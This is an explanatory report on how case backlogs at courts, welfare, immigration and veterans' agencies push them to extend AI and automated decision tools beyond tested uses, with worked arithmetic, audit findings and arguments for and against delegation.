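# How caseload backlogs push public institutions to delegate to AI beyond validated uses

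## Backlogs, delegation and what it means for an AI use to be validated

Courts, welfare offices, tax authorities and immigration services decide whether a person gets a pension, owes a tax, may stay in the country or goes to prison. Many of them receive more cases than their staff can decide, and many have handed parts of the work to software, ranging from simple programmed rules to the large language models behind chatbots. An agency may test a tool carefully on one limited job and then, with the queue still growing, use it for others.

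The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which compensates veterans for service-related illness and injury, offers a small example. In December 2021 it began a pilot at its office in Boise, Idaho, using software to collect blood-pressure readings and prescriptions from treatment records onto a summary sheet. The pilot covered only requests for a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. By May 2022 the department had added asthma and sleep apnea, according to The American Legion's *VBA expands automated claims system* (2022). By January 2023 the project had added 56 diagnostic codes and was operating in eight offices. That month its managers confirmed that a contractor had found faults on every sheet it examined, according to *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). The auditors judged 16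 of 60 decisions wrong, though they mainly blamed the guidance the project gave its staff. VA OIG did not close its recommendation on the sheets' accuracy until December 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the queue caused, because the department expected a wave of new claims but also wanted more consistent decisions and less manual work. Across the whole subject, it is just as hard to tell how far backlogs push public institutions to use tools beyond the job they have been shown to work for, and how much of the push comes from savings targets, campaigns against fraud, or politics.

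### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical office with 100 officials who each decide 10 cases a week clears 1,000 cases a week. If 1,050 arrive each week, the queue grows by 50 a week, or 2,600 over 52 weeks. In general, if *n* officials decide *r* cases each and *a* cases arrive every week, a queue that starts at *B* reaches *B* + (*a* − *nr*)*t* after *t* weeks. If cases are decided in order, a new applicant waits about as many weeks as the length of the queue divided by *nr*. In this office, the wait grows by 2.6 weeks after one year and by more than ten weeks after four, even though the staff work as fast as before.

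These sums show why small time savings look attractive to managers. In a 40-hour week, 10 cases mean four hours each. If every official took 11 or 12 minutes less per case, the office would decide 1,050 a week and the queue would stop growing. Five more officials would have the same effect. Clearing four years' accumulation (10,400 cases) in a single year would be much harder, since the office would have to decide 1,250 a week, at 48 minutes less per case. The sums also treat arrivals as fixed and decisions as final. In practice, some decisions come back as appeals, reviews or corrections, so an office with a high return rate (the share that come back) adds to its own queue.

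The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, resembles the invented office quite closely. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) show that the court received 120,693 cases in 2025 and completed 114,490, a shortfall of about 5%. On 30 June 2026 it had 80,829 open cases, against 38,341 at the end of 2019. Nearly half of that growth came in 2020, during the pandemic, and shortfalls of 2% to 6% in each of the next five years account for most of the rest. The court now completes more cases than it did in 2019, but its intake has risen by just as much. The queue was still growing in the second quarter of 2026, but more slowly, with 28,234 cases in and 27,837 out, a gap of 397.

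Arrivals can also jump suddenly when the law changes. In August 2010 VA began to presume that certain diseases came from exposure to Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the rule required the department to decide 260,000 new and previously refused claims. (Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.) No plausible gain in working speed could clear that many extra claims quickly.

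### Waiting backlogs and enforcement backlogs

A waiting backlog consists of claims, applications or trials that people have brought and that await a decision. British asylum cases form two such queues. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026) separates applications awaiting a first decision by the Home Office, the interior ministry, from appeals against those decisions. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026) puts the queue for a first decision at 41,000 people in November 2026, down from nearly 119,000 in July 2024. The appeals queue has grown instead. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports that it reached a record 90,341 cases at the end of June 2026, more than 17 times its level at the start of the decade. The Home Office figure counts people, while the appeals figure counts cases,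 and one case can cover a family. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, quotes the official June figure for first decisions as 40,168 people, or 32,401 cases. Counted in cases, the appeals queue was therefore almost three times as long as the queue for first decisions.

An enforcement backlog consists of possible overpayments, fraud or lapsed entitlements that an agency wants to check but lacks the staff to. VA has this kind of problem with changes to the bank accounts it pays benefits into. It estimates that one or two in every 1,000 changes are made by thieves redirecting someone else's money. Thomas reports that because investigators cannot look into every change, VA uses a model to pick out likely frauds for them to review.

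Because fraud is so rare here, even a good model mostly flags honest people. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that a model flags 90% of fraudulent changes and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 changes with 150 frauds, it flags 135 frauds and about 1,000 honest changes, so roughly seven in eight flags are false. The flags are still very useful for deciding which files investigators should open, because they cut 100,000 checks to little more than 1,100. But freezing every flagged account would do serious harm, because most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

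The two kinds of backlog put different pressures on an agency. In a waiting backlog, people want an answer and complain when none comes, and delay often costs the agency money as well. The Home Office says hotel rooms for asylum seekers cost £9 million a day at the peak. In an enforcement backlog, hardly anyone outside government is waiting. The pressure comes from finance ministries, auditors and politicians, and a mistake means that someone who never asked for a decision receives a demand for money. The agency also largely chooses the size of its enforcement backlog. If it compares ten years of tax records with ten years of benefit payments, it can have several hundred thousand discrepancies by the next morning and no staff to review them. The hardship of people stuck in a queue is therefore a serious reason to use a tool on a waiting backlog, but a weak reason to use one on an enforcement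 backlog.

The US immigration courts fall somewhere between. The *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Justification* (2026) from EOIR, the Justice Department office that runs these courts, reports 3,666,795 pending cases at the end of December 2025, up from 975,952 in fiscal year 2017. The government opens these cases itself by charging a person with breaking immigration law. Yet most of the people it charges have applied for asylum and are waiting for an answer. TRAC, a research organization whose totals from court records differ from the official ones, counted 3,037,800 active cases at the end of September 2026, 2,259,317 of which involved an asylum application.

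This backlog changed mostly because of policy. In fiscal year 2024 the courts received 1,783,911 new cases and completed 704,829. The next year new cases dropped to 562,370, completions rose to 797,496, and the backlog fell for the first time since 2006. The drop in new cases was about thirteen times as large as the rise in completions. Over the same year the number of permanent immigration judges fell from 735 to 634.

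There is some evidence that backlogs push institutions towards AI, though less than one might expect. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 200 government uses of AI in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. The report says chronic case backlogs put intense pressure on court administrators to try new technology. It gives this as one possible reason for the many uses in the justice system, along with others such as courts' well-structured data, and warns that its sample does not represent government AI in general. EOIR's budget request seeks $36.8 million for information technology, including AI to transcribe hearings and automate some processes. It cites heavy caseloads, but also obsolete equipment, lower long-term costs and a presidential order on American leadership in AI, so the purchase cannot be attributed to the backlog alone.

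### The steps of delegation

Delegation means giving a tool part of the work of deciding a case. The part can be small or large, and it helps to set out the steps in order. For a disability claim they would run as follows:

1. Search: the tool finds the documents that bear on the claim, and an official reads them.
2. Summary: the tool condenses the documents, and the official works from the digest, with the originals to hand.
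3. Sorting: the tool puts claims in an order or into groups, such as urgent, simple or suspicious, which settles who waits and who gets a closer look.
4. Recommendation: the tool proposes an outcome, and the official decides.
5. Decision with sign-off: the tool produces the finished decision, perhaps with the letter, and an official approves it or stops it.
6. End-to-end automation: no official sees the case between application and decision.

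A single agency can delegate at several steps at once. VA's blood-pressure sheets are an example of search and summary. Thomas notes that the department has reported that generative AI, the kind that produces text, will be able to handle document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", which would extend delegation to sorting and recommendation. For some claims by veterans' survivors, VA software has generated the decisions themselves since May 2020.

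The order tracks how much of the work the tool does, but it is a poor guide to how easily anyone will notice a mistake. An official can compare a wrong recommendation with the file but has nothing to compare when a document never arrives, and documents go missing in the early steps. On the blood-pressure sheets, auditors found that some readings and medications were missing and some readings were wrong.

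An agency can also move to a higher level of delegation without changing the software. Each VA sheet included a note that the system did not check every source and that the official still had to review all the evidence manually. The sheet is a search aid for an official who follows the note, but an official with 30 files waiting who reads only the sheet has in effect let the software decide which evidence counts.

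### Rules, scores and language models

This report covers three different technologies that do this work. The oldest is a set of fixed rules, such as granting a claim if the claimant served in a certain place between certain dates and has a certain illness. Staff can read such rules and check them against the law, and the same facts always give the same result. But this consistency also means that a wrong rule causes the same mistake in every case that fits it until someone rewrites it, whereas a tired official's mistakes are scattered. VA's system for survivors' claims extracts data from scanned documents and applies predefined rules, and VA OIG (2026) pointed out that a defect in such a rule keeps recurring.

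To produce a statistical score, a computer looks for patterns in past cases that went with some outcome, such as fraud or missed court dates, and uses them to give each new case a number. The score can be right on average but wrong about a particular person, and it depends on new cases resembling old ones. It may also measure the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Developers usually train these tools on records of re-arrest, but police arrest some groups more than others for similar conduct, so a tool that predicts arrests well may still be bad at predicting crimes.

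Language models, which produce text in response to text, can work through letters, medical notes and witness statements that no rule-writer could have sorted into fixed categories. This makes them tempting to offices with large backlogs of paperwork. They can also leave out a decisive fact or invent one, and the text reads just as smoothly when they do. GAO warns that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they produce an output, which makes errors harder for staff to detect. Suppliers often replace their models, sometimes several times a year.

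In the OECD's sample, rule-based systems were long established in government, statistical learning was used selectively and generative AI use was still limited, so much of the evidence about harm concerns the older, simpler tools. Whichever tool was used, a person whose claim fails needs to know whether anyone checked that it works for cases like theirs.

VA reported 40 uses of AI in its inventory in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025, according to Thomas. Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, because in December 2023 GAO told VA to add required information that was missing from the inventory and to make sure the data followed the instructions. The count also covers the whole department, which runs hospitals as well as paying benefits, and it treats a minor office aid the same as a system that touches thousands of claims. Still, a ninefold rise in about two years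 leaves many uses to test.

### What a validated use consists of

Social scientists call a measurement valid when it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Coston and colleagues apply this idea to decision tools, calling a tool valid if it does what its makers say it does, with acceptable accuracy in real use as well as in the laboratory. They add reliability over time, since a change of policy or population can make a tool unreliable even if it worked well the year before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that an experimental result holds for a stated context under stated conditions, and that applying it to other people, tasks, organizations or versions of the system takes new evidence or a careful argument.

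*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold for deciding whether a tool is good enough. How much evidence an agency needs depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether they can be reversed and what the alternatives are. The paper also argues that the supplier should show what the tool can do and where it fails, while the agency has to justify how it actually uses the tool, with its own cases and decision process.

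A use is therefore validated only for the task, group of cases, working procedure, tool version and consequences for which someone tested it and found it good enough. An agency that changes any of these five parts without new testing has made an extension. Suppose the invented office with 1,000 weekly decisions handles disability benefits and buys a language model to summarize medical letters. It tests the model on 500 claims and finds that 485 summaries, or 97%, contain every fact the decision needs.

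| Part | What the office tested | A change that makes an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing medical letters | The tool also proposes a disability rating |
| Cases | Adults with back and joint conditions | Staff use it on claims for depression |
| Procedure | Officials read the summary, then the full file | Officials read only the summary |
| Version | The model that the supplier delivered in March | The supplier installs a newer model in June |
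| Consequences | Summaries help to decide who needs a medical examination | Summaries help to decide whose payments stop |

The 97% figure fails to validate the new use in every row, but for different reasons. The test measured whether facts were present, so it doesn't show whether a proposed rating is right. Letters about depression describe good and bad weeks in loose prose, and a model that handles a knee scan well may lose that variation. A newer model can be better on average and still omit a detail that the old one kept. When the consequences change, the error rate may stay at 3%, but a missing fact that used to send a claimant on an unnecessary trip to a doctor can now leave them without money for rent.

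Read strictly, the definition would count every software patch as an extension, which would be unworkable for any agency. It is more sensible to count only changes that could plausibly alter how often the tool errs or how serious its errors are, though people will disagree about particular cases. Extending a tool's use does not mean the tool will fail. It may work perfectly well on the new claims, but the office will not know until it tests the tool on them, and if the tool passes, the new use is as valid as the old.

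The VA pilot shows that even the first use of an AI tool may lack sound evidence. The project's internal reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the auditors found deficient. Managers who believed that figure would have thought they were building on a proven tool.

A related idea, function creep, is the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than the one for which people accepted it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". It differs from an extension in that the new use lacks agreement rather than evidence, and either can occur without the other. VA's move from blood pressure to asthma was an extension without function creep, because the purpose stayed the same. If the benefits office used its summaries to look for fraud suspects, that would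 be function creep even if the office had tested the use thoroughly, because claimants never accepted that purpose when they sent in their letters.

Agencies usually respond to both kinds of worry by pointing to human review, in which an official checks the tool's output before it affects the person concerned. GAO uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person keeps full control, reviews the output and makes the final decision. In practice, the person may not do so. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this bias is among officials with too many files.

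At 1,000 claims a week, a 3% failure rate would leave the benefits office with 30 summaries missing a decisive fact. Three of these would get through if officials read the full files and caught nine in ten, but all 30 would if they stopped reading the files. Reading the files also takes up most of the officials' time. VA's auditors found that the blood-pressure sheets did not reduce officials' work, because they still had to go through all the evidence by hand. A summarizing tool may likewise save hardly any time if its users check everything, and the office would have to cut back on checking to save most of the 48 minutes per case it needs to clear its queue.

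## The argument that long waits justify delegating to AI

Someone can accept that a summarizing tool will miss a decisive fact in 3% of cases and still want an overloaded office to use it. They can argue that delay harms people now, that officials also make wrong and inconsistent decisions, and that an agency can audit a tool and then correct it for every case at once. If all three premises are true, an agency that waits for a flawless tool may be choosing the larger harm simply because it is used to delay.

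The most detailed version of this argument comes from American legal scholars and officials of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. In *Government by Algorithm*, a study for a federal advisory body, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) took no general position for or against government AI, but thought well-managed tools could make decisions more efficient, accurate and equitable. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) went further and presented SSA as an example of AI serving due process. Two of its four authors had a stake in that conclusion, since Kurt Glaze developed SSA's main tool and Gerald Ray was a senior official in the office where it began.

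Ministers make the same case. On 29 May 2026 New Zealand's parliament passed a law widening the use of automated benefit decisions. The social development minister, Louise Upston, described it as "delegating straight-forward decision-making to an automated process" to give case managers more time with clients, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). Upston also promised more consistency and fewer errors. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry said the change would not involve generative AI.

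### What waiting costs

Between 2008 and 2019, most SSA claimants who appealed waited more than a year for an answer, and nearly 110,000 applicants died before getting a final decision, according to GAO figures cited by Glaze and colleagues. The delays may not have caused these deaths, since the program serves people with serious illnesses, but a later payment could no longer help those who died. The backlog remained in 2025, when the *Phase One Report* of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits called it unprecedented and the waits long and costly.

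New Zealand officials wrote in the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* that automation had grown to cope with rising demand, and that removing it would slow applications and could push people further into hardship. Their example is the Winter Energy Payment, which helps more than 900,000 people with heating costs. Granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, with each making roughly 38 grants per working day. In June 2026 officials told a parliamentary committee that automating some benefit decisions was a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). They have a point about payments like this one, which is about as good a candidate for software as one could find because the rule is simple, the volume is huge and the money is much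 less useful after the winter.

Small savings on each claim add up when there are millions of claims. A British minister told Parliament that automation had handled 44.46 million benefit claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The average saving was less than five minutes a claim.

In spring 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a congressional committee that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. VA's main tool collects evidence and checks parts of a claim against the rules, such as whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. Devlin said it makes no decisions and cannot deny a claim.

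A 60-day drop matters to veterans whatever caused it, but it does not show that AI was the cause. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that Devlin also credited VA's allocation of resources, better routing of work between offices and quicker access to medical records. In the same testimony, Devlin attributed a 68% fall in one group of pending survivors' claims to prioritizing resources. VA software was already generating some of these decisions years earlier, so its presence alone cannot explain a fall that began in 2025.

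The starting point was also unusually bad. The queue had grown because of the pandemic and the PACT Act, a 2022 law that extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. Some improvement was likely once that surge had passed. The average wait among completed claims also tends to drop after an office has worked through its oldest files, even if nobody is working faster. VA could learn much more by comparing similar claims processed with and without the tool over the same months.

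### How often officials are wrong

The argument for delegation can hold even if a tool is not very accurate, provided the officials it helps or replaces are often wrong. Engstrom and colleagues report that some SSA judges who hear disability appeals have granted benefits more than 90% of the time and others less than 10%. Different judges may see different cases, so we can't tell from this gap how many decisions were wrong, but differences between claimants probably don't explain all of it. SSA also has limited means of narrowing the gap through internal oversight, because courts have held that earlier efforts violated the judges' independence.

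Backlogs make officials less accurate. Glaze and colleagues describe how SSA staff with heavy caseloads developed shortcuts that skipped steps of the required analysis. These shortcuts usually led to an acceptable result, but not always, and the agency's appeals office found that nearly all such errors were inadvertent. A fair comparison therefore measures the tool against officials working under this pressure, rather than against an ideal official with a whole day for each file.

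VA has a similar problem when it cuts benefits. Projecting from a sample of 229 cases, VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 (34%) of 27,100 cases closed in 2024 in which they had proposed to reduce or end a veteran's disability payments. In about 4,000 cases, staff did not give the veteran proper notice. Others had wrong effective dates or incomplete records, and in about 1,000, staff never made a final decision on the proposed cut.

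Many of the errors behind the 34% were procedural. Only about 4,000 cases, or 15% of the total, led to wrong payments, and some of those were too high, so the share of veterans who lost money they deserved is lower than 34%. In one case, VA cut a veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100% to 10% after sending a letter that gave the wrong reason. The auditors counted $26,600 as underpaid over two years because VA had to send a correct letter before any cut, although the cut itself may have been justified. In another case, a clerk closed a file too early, and VA later overpaid a veteran with lung cancer by about $43,000.

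VA OIG attributed many of the faulty letters to offices writing their own templates because they had no standard letter. It recommended standard letters and an automated report to catch forgotten cases. So some of these human errors came from too little automation. But the auditors also wanted another person to review certain final decisions, which would take more staff time.

VA's accuracy on new claims depends on whether one counts issues or whole claims. An issue is a single question within a claim, such as whether a knee injury dates from military service. The department reported that staff decided 94% of issues correctly, the best result in two years, but only 83.31% of whole claims, which means that about one veteran's claim in six contained a mistake. If staff get each issue right 94% of the time and their errors are independent, they will get all of a three-issue claim right 0.94³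 of the time, or about 83%. VA officials prefer the issue rate because it shows where the errors occur.

Neither figure compares the tool with unaided staff, because VA employees already use it. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) cites employees who blame the tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A tool can more easily outperform staff who make many errors, but someone still has to measure both error rates on the same cases.

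### Correcting every case at once

An agency that finds a common mistake among its officials has to retrain hundreds of people and hope that they remember, whereas one change to a program can fix a mistake for everyone. SSA's Insight tool instead uses software to catch officials' own mistakes. It checks draft decisions for about 30 possible problems, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist or a rule that does not fit the claimant's age. SSA includes a check only if it is right more than 80% of the time, and staff decide what to do about each warning.

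The evidence that Insight works is encouraging but thin. SSA's internal studies linked it to better and faster work. When the agency's inspector general surveyed users, 80% found the warnings accurate, but only 30% thought the tool saved time. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. In another experiment, SSA grouped similar appeals so that staff could handle them one after another, and reported 12% less processing time. But participation was voluntary, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that keener staff may have been more likely to sign up.

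For tools that influence decisions more directly, Engstrom and colleagues propose that agencies reserve a random sample of cases for officials to decide without the tool. A growing gap between decisions made with and without the tool would be a sign that it was going wrong or that staff had begun to defer to it too much. The gap would not show which decisions were right, so someone would have to examine the cases behind it.

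A held-back sample would also be slow to reveal small problems. Suppose the invented office with 1,000 decisions a week holds back 50 of them, and its officials normally refuse 20% of claims. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), it would need about 3,300 held-back claims to notice a 2-point rise in refusals, which would take 66 weeks. VA updates its own tool every six to eight weeks. On that schedule, the office would have changed the tool at least eight times before it had an answer about the original version, so quick corrections would make it harder to know how accurate the current version is.

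A shared error can also concentrate harm on one group of claimants. Two offices might each get 1,500 claims wrong in a year. If tired officials make the mistakes, the people they refuse have little in common, and many would have succeeded with a different official. If a tool mishandles one kind of evidence, all 1,500 may have the same illness, and a reviewer who relies on the tool will probably refuse them again. Once the agency knows about the fault, it may be able to find everyone affected with a single search of its records, but it may take longer to notice the fault because no similar claimants succeeded.

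Something similar happened to the winter payment that New Zealand's officials had used as their example. A 2025 law requires the ministry to review several benefits at least once every 52 weeks. NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the winter payment was missing from the list of payments exempt from suspension, so a pensioner could lose it during a review of another benefit. The mistake was in the legislation, not the software. The payment season began on 1 May 2026, but the failure did not surface until mid-August, by which time 6,270 pensioners had missed out, according to the Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a union statement that cites the ministry's internal review.

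### Weighing speed against mistakes

Suppose a tool brings payment forward by 60 days, the improvement VA reported, for claimants due $1,000 a month, but raises wrongful denials by 2 percentage points. Suppose each wrongful denial costs the claimant a year's payments, or $12,000. If the agency never makes up the payments missed during the wait, faster payment is worth $2,000 a claim. The added denials cost an average of $240 a claim (2% of $12,000), so the tool appears well worth using.

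The answer changes if the agency later pays for the missed months. The claimant then gets the $2,000 either way, and the harm of waiting comes from getting the money late, through debt or unpaid rent. If a delayed dollar loses a tenth of its value, the gain from speed is only $200, and the tool does slightly more harm than good. In general, let *m* be the monthly payment, *t* the months saved, *s* the share of value lost through delay, *d* the rise in wrongful denials and *c* the cost of each. The tool helps claimants on average when *s* × *m* × *t* is greater than *d* × *c*. With these numbers, the tool breaks even when a delayed dollar loses 12 cents of its value.

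The comparison also depends on what happens to people after a wrongful denial. If they win on appeal after a year and receive everything they missed, they too lose only the value of having the money sooner. If they never appeal, they may lose far more than $12,000. Glaze and colleagues put the typical lifetime value of a successful SSA disability claim at about $270,000.

| What the agency makes good | Gain from speed, per claim | Cost of added denials, per claim |
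|---|---|---|
| Nothing; denied claimants lose a year's payments | $2,000 | $240 |
| Late payments only; denied claimants lose a year's payments | $200 | $240 |
| Late payments, and denials after a year | $200 | $24 |
| Late payments only; denied claimants lose $270,000 | $200 | $5,400 |

The third row uses the same loss of a tenth for a year's delay. That is probably too low, but tripling it would raise the cost only to $72. An agency that pays arrears and reliably finds its wrongful denials can therefore justify a fast tool with a somewhat higher error rate, but the same tool is very hard to defend if many people give up after a refusal.

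Averages don't show how severe some losses are or who bears them. A claimant who is evicted during a long wait loses much more than a tenth of each delayed dollar, and back pay will not restore the home. But nearly everyone shares the gains from speed, while two people in every hundred bear all the harm from the added denials. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon compared New Zealand's reform to electronic airline tickets, which freed staff for other work. The Otago Daily Times editorial *AI needs scrutiny* replied that a ticketing failure might make someone miss a flight, whereas a benefit error could leave them without any income.

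An agency can avoid much of this dilemma by using the tool only to speed up approvals. SSA has a model that identifies claims likely to succeed on evidence that staff can obtain quickly. For some years from 2010, SSA let examiners grant these claims without consulting a medical expert, but still required them to consult one before a denial. SSA built another model to move likely awards up the queue for hearings, and did not show its scores to the people deciding the cases. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, when only 2.5% to 3% normally ended that way. This overestimate did little damage because a wrong score changed only a person's place in the queue, but it would have been a serious fault if SSA had used the scores to decide cases.

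New Zealand's automation plans go well beyond faster approvals. Officials said publicly that automation was for simple decisions that need no discretion, but the Ministry of Social Development acknowledged in its impact statement that it already used automation in some processes involving discretionary decisions. It also proposed to keep automatically stopping payments when people do not submit a new medical certificate on time, with extensions for those who have a good reason. Saving money was a motive as well as reducing waiting times. A ministry budget fact sheet projected savings of about NZ$158 million from the wider use of automation.

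The yearly reviews show what can go wrong when an agency automates checks on people who already receive benefits. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decisions would handle parts of the reviews and free up frontline staff. Instead, staff fell behind with the paperwork, and the ministry wrongly cut the benefits of 14,450 people. The Public Service Association blames the loss of more than 700 jobs at the ministry, and as a union it has an interest in saying so. But the ministry's own review found that automatic emails warning people of a suspension had led more of them to contact already overloaded staff.

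## The argument that pressure strips away safeguards

Critics of delegation doubt that an agency with a long queue will keep testing a fast tool and looking for its wrongful denials, because both take staff time. They argue that even with careful officials and good software, a series of decisions that each look sensible under pressure can leave a tool doing work nobody has tested it for, with hardly anyone checking the results.

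### How a tested tool spreads

In the invented benefits office, the process might go like this:

1. A minister promises to halve the queue by a certain date, and newspapers start reporting its length every month.
2. The office tests its summarizing tool on back and joint claims, because the letters are short and staff usually agree on the right answer.
3. Managers judge the tool by the minutes it saves per claim. They have this figure within weeks, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may need a year to win an appeal.
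4. Back and joint claims now move quickly, so harder claims make up more of the queue, and the office starts using the tool on depression and chronic pain.
5. Officials who still read every file save almost no time. Managers raise the daily quota, and staff begin to rely on the summary alone.
6. The recorded error rate stays low because hardly anyone compares summaries with files. Managers take this as proof that the tool works and look for other claims to use it on.

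The office could interrupt this process with only two officials. At four hours a file, they could re-read 20 random files a week, or more than 1,000 a year, and would soon notice if the share of faulty summaries had risen from 3% to 10%. But they would otherwise decide 20 cases a week, so a queue already growing by 50 cases a week would grow by 70. The minister would see that increase long before anyone saw the results of the re-reading.

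VA's blood-pressure project partly fits the critics' account. It spread to many other conditions while its own reviewers reported perfect accuracy. Contrary to that account, the sheets hardly saved staff any time.

### What overloaded officials do

The idea that heavy caseloads change how officials decide is much older than these tools. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) described teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have some freedom in how they treat people. They usually have too many cases to handle each one individually, so they develop routines, and Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy people actually experience. An observer in one American court found that 72% of cases took a minute or less.

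Agencies also ration services by making them harder to get. In the chapter *Rationing Services*, Lipsky lists long waits, complicated forms and a lack of information among the obstacles that discourage people from applying. Seven New York welfare centers reduced their acceptance rates for new cases by 17% after the city tightened the application process, partly by demanding more documents. An agency can therefore shorten its queue without helping more people, and this will count as success if its target measures only the length of the queue.

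Lipsky also observed that staff shift their effort towards whatever their agency measures. When an employment agency began judging its counselors by job placements, the counselors gave more attention to clients who were easy to place. Housing inspectors could raise their output by spending less time on each building and lowering their standards. An office that judges a tool by the minutes it saves gives its staff a similar reason to read less.

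His remarks on pilot programs fit AI tools particularly well. A well-funded pilot can give each client plenty of attention, but if it succeeds, officials consider it too expensive for general use and look for a cheaper version, which may leave out what made the pilot work. An AI pilot in which experienced staff checked every output would validate the tool together with that checking, and would provide little evidence of how the tool performs without it.

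Lipsky also didn't expect extra capacity to relieve the pressure for long, because better public services attract more users. New lanes on the Long Island Expressway similarly attracted more drivers until the traffic jams returned. This effect is more plausible for free advice or health care than for criminal trials, which defendants do not choose.

Lipsky's examples come from American services of the 1960s and 1970s, and his book describes common tendencies with many exceptions. It is also about people, and software does not take shortcuts because it is tired. But managers decide which cases the software handles, and officials decide how closely to check it, so the same pressures can still affect the result.

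### Who pays for the errors

The critics' argument depends heavily on how much an agency suffers from its own mistakes. Let *g* be what the agency gains from speed on each case, *e* the error rate, *c* the harm that an average error does, and *q* the share of that harm that returns to the agency through appeals, compensation, lawsuits or bad publicity. For a decision about extending a tool, *e* should count only the errors that the extension adds. An agency that considers only its own costs extends the tool when

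*g* > *q* × *e* × *c*.

Society as a whole bears *e* × *c*.

Suppose an extension saves half an hour of an official's time, worth $20, but adds the same wrongful denials as in the earlier example, at an average harm of $240 a case (2% of $12,000). If the agency bears 5% of that harm, the extension costs it $12 a case and saves it $20. The agency gains $8 a case, or $8,000 a week if it handles 1,000 cases a week.

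Claimants also gain from speed, by $200 a case in that example if the agency pays arrears. The total gain is then $220, which is $20 less than the harm, but the agency would still go ahead unless *q* was above about 8%. In an enforcement backlog there is no $200 gain, and the same error would leave society $220 worse off per case.

Less checking worsens the incentive. It lets more errors through but also lowers *q*, because an agency seldom pays for errors that nobody has found. If the added error rate doubles to 4% while *q* falls from 5% to 2%, the harm rises from $240 to $480 a case, but the agency's own cost drops from $12 to $9.60.

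An agency may look much harder for overpayments than for wrongful denials, because it loses money when it pays someone who does not qualify and saves money when it wrongly refuses someone who then gives up. Lipsky pointed out that public agencies usually lose little by failing their clients, who often have nowhere else to go, and that welfare agencies may even win approval for having fewer clients.

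Making agencies pay for all the harm they cause would only partly solve the problem. With *q* at 100%, the office would compare its own $20 gain with $240 in harm and reject the tool, even if faster answers were worth $300 to each claimant. It would need some credit for the benefits of speed, as well as responsibility for the errors.

The formula also leaves out legal duties and professional pride, which keep many officials from using a tool they distrust. It describes an incentive, which an agency can resist. The agency also has to estimate *e*, often with very little evidence.

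### Why the spread meets little resistance

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that policymakers, and even many critics of AI, tend to assume that a tool in use works. They then debate its fairness or transparency without asking whether it does its job. In the formula, an agency that makes this assumption sets *e* close to zero and counts only the time saved.

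One of their examples began in 2014, when a BBC program showed that people were cheating on English tests that foreign students needed for British visas. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for someone else. It marked 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began canceling visas anyway. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%, which would mean 340 to 10,200 false accusations among the roughly 34,000 tests marked invalid. Pressure to act against cheating, rather than a backlog of applications, drove this use of the technology.

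Some agencies continue despite evidence of poor performance. Raji and colleagues report that New York's transit authority continued with facial recognition after a pilot with a 100% error rate. Las Vegas police used images classed as unsuitable in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Such images make false matches more likely, so tests on good photographs would not have shown how well the system worked in practice.

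Appeals may not reveal the errors either. Idaho limited assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities using a formula whose designers had discarded two-thirds of the underlying records because of errors and nonsensical data. Officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has argued more generally that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them.

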